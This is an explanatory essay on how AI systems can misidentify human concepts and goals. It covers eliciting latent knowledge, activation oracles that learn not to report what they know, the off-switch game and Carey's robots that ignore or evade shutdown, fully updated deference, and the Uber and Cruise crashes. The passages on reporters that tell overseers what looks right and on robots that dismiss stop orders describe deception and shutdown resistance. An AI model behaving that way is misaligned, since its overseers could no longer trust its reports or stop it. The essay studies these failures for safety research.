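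A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define, the commenter argues, that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model, whereas an agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to learn what one is under its new physics. The commenter still thinks it is a real problem to get agents to care about things in the world, but considers the diamond example a poor description of it. The objection is stronger now that engineers train networks instead of writing their ontologies by hand. With a trained network, though, people don't even have an old ontology to translate from, and they have to find out which parts of the network's internal state correspond to the things they care about.

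### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this version of the problem, now usually called ELK. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

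To predict the footage correctly in such cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and this representation is its latent knowledge. Christiano and his colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were confident of the answer, then rely on it in cases they could not judge themselves.

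Christiano and colleagues describe two things the reporter might learn to do, assuming that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one variable for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables by checking which points the diamond occupies and whether they lie inside the room. De Blanc used φ for the same purpose. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

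In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so the two reporters give identical answers and earn the same reward, however many cases there are. Mistakes by the people would favour the human simulator. If they mislabel 1 per cent of 10,000 cases, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator loses marks on those 100 cases for answering correctly.

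### Why better data and penalties may not be enough

A person could create more informative cases by operating the vault, trying to fool other people and then labeling the footage truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But one that simulates a very careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would pass the new tests and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

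AI assistants could teach people that physics. However, training a network may produce knowledge more efficiently than any process that explains it to people, so the predictor could still use physics that people haven't learned. A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, searches for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. The best net might have no variable for the diamond. Like the diamond maximizer, the people labelling the footage would then have excellent predictions but no way to find what they care about in their model.

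Christiano and colleagues also looked for penalties that would make training more likely to produce the direct translator than the human simulator. A penalty on complexity might work because the simulator needs a whole model of a person, while the translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor. But the simulator's complexity stays fixed as the predictor grows, and the translator may have to become more complex. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness but is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

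Another penalty applies to reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's computation, where the predicted footage appears. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops at that point and answers "safe" uses less of the computation than an honest reporter does.

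The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, later invited outside proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers changed when the predictor's internal state changed. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person who saw the footage would find believable.

ARC's method rejects a strategy if anyone can describe a single plausible case in which it fails, so these counterexamples do not show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

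### Reading the internal state of language models

Experiments with language models now test something close to a reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracle models to answer English questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words, followed by the question. The roughly one million training examples consisted of questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words before or after the passage that produced the activations.

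One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed secret instructions given to it in coded form. The oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the earlier methods. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any of these specially trained models.

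A correct answer does not prove that the oracle read it from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained on activations from the model Llama 3 averaged 64 per cent correct, and so did the same kind of model given only the original text and the question. In a further test, the researchers gave the reader facts that the other model lacked, and the reader often answered from its own knowledge. This resembles the human simulator, since the answers sound right but don't come from the activations.

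More training on the model under study doesn't always produce a better reader. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained only on the original model recovered the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word recovered it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word only 35 per cent. A simple classifier could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to report it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret.

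In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together without human answers. One described an activation in words, and the other tried to rebuild the original activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the original variance. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to alter Claude's state. The edit succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

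The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

This method rewards only descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation. It never rewards a description for agreeing with a person's judgement, so it removes the most direct pressure towards a human simulator. But it does not reward truth either, and some descriptions contained false details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use indirect evidence to check whether the method could detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being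 tested. The descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under many levels of oversight quality, with the level included in the input, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve.

The researchers planted most of the secrets in these experiments themselves and could express them in a few English words. The hardest SmartVault cases, by contrast, involve facts that nobody can check and perhaps concepts that people don't have.

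### Whether learned concepts converge on human ones

If networks tend to learn the concepts people already use, the direct translator may be simple and easy to find. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify conditions under which one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables, meaning quantities that a model uses without observing them directly. Each agent's latent variables must fully explain the connection between the two parts. An agent can be sure that its own variable is a function of the other agent's if its variable meets two conditions:

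- Mediation: once the variable is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. An approximate example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. A sample from either end of the container reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules at one end reveal almost nothing about those at the other. Another agent might never use the word "temperature", but if its variables explain everything the two samples have in common, the temperature can be calculated from those variables.

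Without redundancy there is no guarantee, because the other agent could use the complete state of the first sample as its latent variable, which also explains the connection. That agent's variables would then lack any concept that the first sample does not determine. Wentworth and Lorell prove that both results still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately, but natural latents do not always exist.

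Two frames of video from the SmartVault would not be enough to make "the diamond is real" a natural latent, because a perfect fake looks like a real diamond in both. Two chips cut from the stone might be enough, but the theorem would apply only if the predictor and the person made the same predictions about those chips, and the predictor has learned to predict only what the camera shows.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things words could refer to. Researchers have found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks. People can often merge separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common representations.

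An older study, *Asking without Telling* (2020), recovered categories from two early language models, ELMo and BERT, without supplying the categories people use. Some matched human categories, such as ELMo's category for people and BERT's for dates. But both models split the basic roles in a sentence, such as who did what to whom, into many finer categories.

Li and colleagues found a sharper difference between networks when they trained Ministral, a model from another family, to read Llama 3's activations. Ministral answered only about 8 per cent of the factual questions correctly, whereas Llama 3 answered more than 60 per cent when reading its own activations. This shows that Ministral cannot easily learn to read Llama 3's code, but the two networks could still have the same concepts in different codes. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might think mostly in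 human concepts, or partly in alien ways that have no short explanation. They also thought that models might become harder to understand as they overtook people.

Even with full convergence, the agents would still have to find out which of their words refer to the same natural latents, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists.

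## Robots that infer what people want from a fixed set of goals

A hand-written goal can lose its meaning when the agent's ontology changes, and it can also be wrong from the start. Many designers therefore have the robot infer the goal from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot needs a set of candidate goals, which is its hypothesis space, and a model of how a person with each goal would behave. It then looks for the goals that best explain the behaviour it sees.

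### A push away from the body

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup near a person. In the opening example, the arm passes too close to the person, who pushes it away. The robot tracks distance from the table but cannot represent distance from people.

The robot gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as height above the table. Φ stands for the feature totals along a path and θ for the weights. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot works out the path the push would lead to and changes its weights:

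new θ = old θ − α × (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

The number α sets the size of the step. Suppose height is the only feature, and its total along the planned path is 20. The person pushes mostly outwards but also slightly down, so the total falls to 18. With α at 0.1, the weight on height rises by 0.2. The robot now penalizes height more, so it plans a path closer to the table but no further from the person.

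Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights would not prevent this. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot would still treat the push as evidence about which of its goals is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

### Learning less from a push that nothing explains

Their repair relies on effort. Somebody who wanted a lower path would push down, and a push that goes mostly outwards is a wasteful way to lower the arm. The robot can therefore measure how efficiently a push produced the changes it can represent. In the extended version, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, call this measure situational confidence and estimate it as

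β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is how much the robot assumes people mind the effort. Suppose k = 3, λ = 1, and the person pushes 3 units down and 4 outwards. The strength of the push is 5, but 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β is 3/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.09. If the person instead pushes 3 units down and only 0.5 outwards, β is 6.

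To find out which values are typical, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm for a stated purpose. They then computed β with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model, and it was significantly higher with the feature. From these records the robot can estimate the probability q that its own features explain a new push, and it scales the update accordingly:

new θ = old θ − α × q × (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

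If q is 0.05, the outward push raises the weight on height by 0.01 instead of 0.2. The robot has to solve for q and the new weights together, because q also depends on how well the new weights fit the push. A low q acts like the lower learning rate in SafeBayes, except that the robot sets q separately for each push.

Another 12 people tried both the ordinary update and the cautious one in person. They corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. When the feature was missing, the cautious update led to a significantly smaller gap between the features of the path the robot took and those of the path it should have taken (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less. When the feature was present, the two updates did about equally well.

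In a survey, participants reported less unwanted learning with the cautious update, but they did not rate it significantly better at finishing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since the method keeps the robot from learning something wrong but does not help it learn what the person meant. The study did not include the push away from the body.

### When a listed goal happens to fit

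The 2020 version also tested full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's possible goals were efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every goal, because distance from the person was not among them. From a different starting position, however, some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and after one of these the robot was highly confident that the person cared about distance from the laptop.

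The method can also give low confidence to a correct goal that is in the space. By the robot's measure of closeness to the table, the best motion is to lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration often fit the correct goal poorly, though all 12 together supported it. Bobu and colleagues note that low confidence does not show whether a goal is missing or the model of how people act is wrong. They also expect missing goals to be harder to detect in a richer set, because any single push is likely to fit some goal in it.

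The robot still has no way to learn to keep its distance. Bobu and colleagues suggest switching to a larger set of goals when confidence is low, but somebody has to supply that set. A person, or perhaps a language model given a description of the scene, could propose "distance from the body" as a new feature. The confidence estimate can help test the proposal, since the recorded pushes should look more efficient once the model includes the right feature. But a feature that is only correlated with the right one could also pass this test, as the laptop did.

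### The off-switch game

A robot's response to input it cannot explain matters most when the input is an order to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off.

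Suppose the robot gives an 80 per cent probability to U = 2 and 20 per cent to U = −5. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the person will stop the robot if U = −5. The robot therefore gains 1 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

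People make mistakes, and the same researchers show that a robot may act without waiting if it is fairly sure of U and doubts the person's judgement. They think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

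### A stop order treated as noise

The robot must consider values below zero, so its hypothesis space has to include them. Suppose the designer has listed two goals, which the robot thinks are equally likely. An action is worth +1 under one goal and +2 under the other. Under the person's true goal, the action is worth −5, so the person orders the robot to stop.

The robot assumes that people occasionally make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, with the noise level set to 1, the chance of a stop order is 1/(1 + e^U), where U is the value of the action. The chance is 27 per cent if the action is worth +1 and 12 per cent if it is worth +2. A stop order raises the robot's belief in +1 from 50 to 69 per cent and lowers the expected value of the action from 1.5 to 1.31. This is still more than the 0 it would get from stopping, so the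 robot carries on. The table also shows a second robot, whose designer gave −5 a prior probability of 1 per cent and split the rest evenly. Each further order counts as independent evidence.

| Stop orders | Expected value with +1 and +2 only | Belief in −5 with all three goals | Expected value with all three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1% | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 19% | 0.01 |
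| 3 | 1.08 | 48% | −1.86 |
| 10 | 1.00 | more than 99.9% | −5.00 |

The second robot stops at the third order. The first never stops, because its estimate of the action's value always stays between +1 and +2. Like the coin agent, the first robot only compares its hypotheses with each other, so after ten orders it is almost certain that the action is worth +1, even though ten stop orders in a row would have a probability of about 2 in a million if that were true.

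The first robot would also rather act at once than wait for the person, since it values acting at once at 1.5 and waiting at 1.25. If its designer had programmed it to assume that people never make mistakes, it would be indifferent between the two. But then a stop order would have zero probability under both goals, so Bayes' rule would be undefined if the person gave one, as it was when the coin landed on its edge.

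A confidence estimate like the robot arm's would detect the problem here, because somebody who orders a stop every time is clearly not acting on +1 or +2, but the robot would still need a way to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with somebody could stop and ask for clarification, while one that assists people nearby could dismiss corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. Dismissing the push away from the body at least keeps the robot arm from learning something false about the table. But if the robot here dismissed the stop order, it would take an action worth −5.

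### Carey's examples

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied to the off-switch result with cases of this kind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot and a person pursue a goal that only the person knows.

Carey's robot knows the goal except for one number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. One time in twenty, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. The other cases can contribute an average gain of at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever orders they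 give.

Adding a shutdown order does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey that order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average, because it earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. But hard-coding fails if the robot can reach the reward by a route on which nobody can shut it down. The faulty robot takes that route because it expects people to sometimes order a shutdown by mistake.

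Carey also tried giving the robot a reward for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down and produce nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on works if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even slightly.

Another safeguard has the robot obey every order for a trial period while it checks whether its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey describes a robot that treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The person keeps ordering the better one, and the robot records each order under the shared label, so its predictions look perfect. When the trial ends, it performs the worse action every time. The check cannot detect the flaw in the robot's ontology because it uses the same ontology.

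Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the goals, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The robot should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty about its goal may give a robot only a temporary reason to obey, even if its code has no errors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this problem, called fully updated deference, as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. If an AI is unsure of its own goal and people know more about that goal than it does, they can argue that it should let them shut it down. But according to the LessWrong page *updated deference*, the AI can do better still by observing people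 until it has learned everything it can from them. After that, it has no further reason to defer.

If the true goal is in the space and the model of human behaviour is accurate, this may do little harm. The robot with three goals learns that the action is worth −5 and then stops without being told. The robot with two goals finishes learning with an estimate of +1, and after that it learns nothing from a stop order. Learning about people also doesn't guarantee that an agent will serve them. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* notes that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn what people want, because the knowledge is useful to it.

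The simplest reply from defenders of the approach is to widen the set of goals. In the table, a 1 per cent prior on −5 was enough to make the robot stop. Other clearly negative values would also work, so the designer need not guess −5 exactly. But the designer has to know which kinds of goal to add. The robot arm could allow every possible weight on height, positive or negative, and still misinterpret the push.

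Others favour nonparametric models, which can become more complex as data arrive. Such a model might let the action have any value, with a bell-shaped prior centred on 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A single stop order then lowers the expected value to about −0.3, and the robot stops at once. No other reply handles this case as well. But even a very flexible model computes values from inputs that the designer chose. If those inputs are height and speed, it has to give the same value to two paths that match in both, even if one passes close to somebody's face.

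A third proposal is to keep the robot permanently uncertain. Uncertainty between +1 and +2 doesn't help, so the robot must also consider values below zero. Suppose the designer reserves a fixed share of belief for an unlisted goal that values the action at −5, and the robot never updates that share. With a share of 10 per cent, the action still has an expected value of 0.68 after the first stop order, so the robot carries on. With more than 23 per cent, the robot would not act even before an order. It acts by default and stops at the first order only if the share is between about 21 and 23 per cent. If the robot can update the share, the designer doesn't have to set it so precisely, but the robot then just has a wider set of goals and can still lose its uncertainty.

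In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for people. This value fell more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Wrong models of how people behave

Even if the true goal is in the set, a robot can infer the wrong one because its model of how goals lead to behaviour is inaccurate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the three standard models of behaviour tolerate. The optimality model assumes that people always choose the best action. In the Boltzmann rationality model, the probability that they choose an action rises exponentially with its value. In the maximal causal entropy model, they trade off reward against keeping their behaviour random.

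The optimality model tolerates no errors, while the Boltzmann model tolerates some. If the robot only needs to learn which behaviour is best, the Boltzmann model works as long as people take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. If the robot needs to rank all possible ways of behaving, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong noise level. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, or a wrong model of how actions change the world.

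In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the assumed discount rate would lead to a goal similar to the true one. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both goals rank all ways of behaving identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred goal and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and two goals that far apart are almost unrelated.

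Suppose a goal gives a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, the penalty counts as 900 on entry and cancels the reward. The pair then doesn't affect behaviour, so a robot that assumes a rate of 0.9 cannot tell whether it is part of the person's goal. At a rate of 0.89, the penalty counts as only 890, and each visit brings a net gain of 10. With a larger reward and penalty, that gain can outweigh everything the person really wants.

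Small errors in the record of behaviour can be just as damaging. In the stop-order model, a person orders a stop 49.975 per cent of the time if they value the action at +0.001, and 50.025 per cent of the time if they value it at −0.001. A tiny error in the observed frequency would therefore reverse the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the goal has this weakness, even if all the goals have the same overall size.

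These are worst-case results, and many real goals may be easier to infer. A designer can also rule out some bad cases by narrowing the set of goals. For example, if a goal can reward only a single kind of step, a wrong discount rate may do no harm. This protects against some errors in the model of behaviour, but a narrower set is more likely to leave out the true goal. The robot could instead try to learn the model of behaviour along with the goal, but Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both from the same data.

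A common mistake in interpreting behaviour is to overlook that people choose some things only for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, she would be glad of a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumed she preferred the taste would cook her more vegetables.

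One analysis uses a simple world with three states, which can be pictured as ordinary days worth 0, a day of packing worth −1 and a holiday worth 100. Suppose the chance to pack comes after about 1,000 ordinary days, and an agent that has started packing can continue for ever. The best plan is to pack for one day and then go on holiday, which earns about 0.1 a day on average. Now suppose the learned goal wrongly values a day of packing at +5 because packing leads to a holiday. Packing for ever then appears to earn 5 a day, against about 0.1 for going on holiday, so the agent never leaves and its true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible average.

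Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards from people's comparisons can produce this error. The method assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour only by the rewards within it, but they may also consider what is likely to come next. If each clip shows a single step, the method learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two, which can still be enough to keep the agent packing.

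## Driverless cars and events outside their categories

A driverless car also has to infer goals, because where other people on the road will be in a few seconds depends on what they are trying to do. Its software typically sorts detected objects into categories, predicts a path for each one and steers clear of those paths. Two well-documented crashes show what can happen when an event does not fit the categories. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street.

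### The Uber crash in Tempe

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph as she walked into its path from the left. The sequence of events comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), whose investigators had the data the car recorded.

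Uber's software had four labels for the objects it detected: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and, for anything it could not identify, "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and so lost its estimate of the object's speed and direction.

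| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
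| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Just after each change of label, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software used the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until she was already partly there. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software took her for a stationary object and planned to pass to her right, the direction she was walking in.

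Uber's software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. If it labelled someone a pedestrian continuously, it could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere. It never labelled this woman a pedestrian, and doing so might have helped only if it had kept the label. The NTSB attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong paths to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This design flaw explains the paths better than the labels, since the software chose a label before it considered goals. The software's hypothesis space therefore included a path across the road, but the software had no goal that would lead a pedestrian to cross away from a crosswalk.

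Uber's software changed her label more than half a dozen times in four seconds. An engineer might have suspected from this that none of the labels fitted, much as the robot arm's low confidence indicated that none of its goals explained a push. But each time the label changed, the software discarded the evidence that she was moving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. This fix required no new label or goal, because her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

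### Late braking and an inattentive operator

The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet from the point of collision, and a steady deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted a collision, stopping in time would have required a deceleration of more than 8.

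The software then switched to its emergency rules, which delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

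Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in such a case. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard.

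Uber's software also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system did not need to predict her path from far away, because it only had to brake once she was on a collision course.

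The missing goal therefore helps explain why the software did not react for more than four seconds after detecting her, but not why the car had no working backup.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The woman in San Francisco was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan knocked her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software treated a wheel slip caused by her body as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have gone on for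 up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car pulled over. After a collision, part of the software determined the car's response based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay still. The software classified this collision as a side impact and had the car pull over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and developed an update that, it said, would have kept the car where it was. The company estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

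Cruise did not publish the software's list of situations, so the filing does not establish whether the list included "person under the car". The category may have been missing, or the software may have had it and failed to select it. Koopman gives some support to the second explanation. The car's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors, and the software tracked her only intermittently during the two seconds before impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified them.

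Koopman describes a clearer omission from before the impact, when the software did not consider that the Nissan and the woman might collide with each other. It had predicted paths for both, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, those paths were consistent with a collision. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car kept its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated. It could have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact.

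Cruise's staff had trouble imagining the event even after it happened. Some described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" or an "insane hypothetical". Koopman also warns that the commissioned reports are heavily redacted in places, and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favorably as possible.

According to *ODI Resume* (2025), the note closing an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused an injury. Cruise had gone out of business by the time the agency closed the case in January 2025.

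### What each car did with something it could not identify

The Uber car detected the woman early but had no suitable goal to assign to her, so it did not slow down. The Cruise car recognised a pedestrian for most of the approach and braked hard, but late. Its software then either had no suitable response to a person underneath the car or failed to choose one.

Both cars had a default for objects they could not identify, and Cruise's was better. Uber's software assumed an unknown object would stay still. Cruise's software treated something in the road as a possible person, so the car made an emergency stop even though it had lost track of her as a pedestrian. The designers could set either default without knowing what the object would be.

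Cruise had no equally cautious default for what to do after the stop. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. A waiting car can block traffic. Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for this, and Koopman suggests the criticism may have influenced the design. Waiting is easier to justify after a detected collision, when a short delay may prevent a serious injury, than after every unfamiliar observation.

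### Waymo's recent failures

Waymo has recalled its software several times since late 2025. At least two of these recalls concerned something the cars had detected.

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drove on too early. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to a software update that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the update some wrongly inferred that they were in a bus's way and moved to clear its path. Waymo corrected this in November 2025. A year later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), regulators opened an inquiry into further cases of cars passing stopped school buses, most of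 them after the correction. Waymo's first explanation may therefore have been incomplete.

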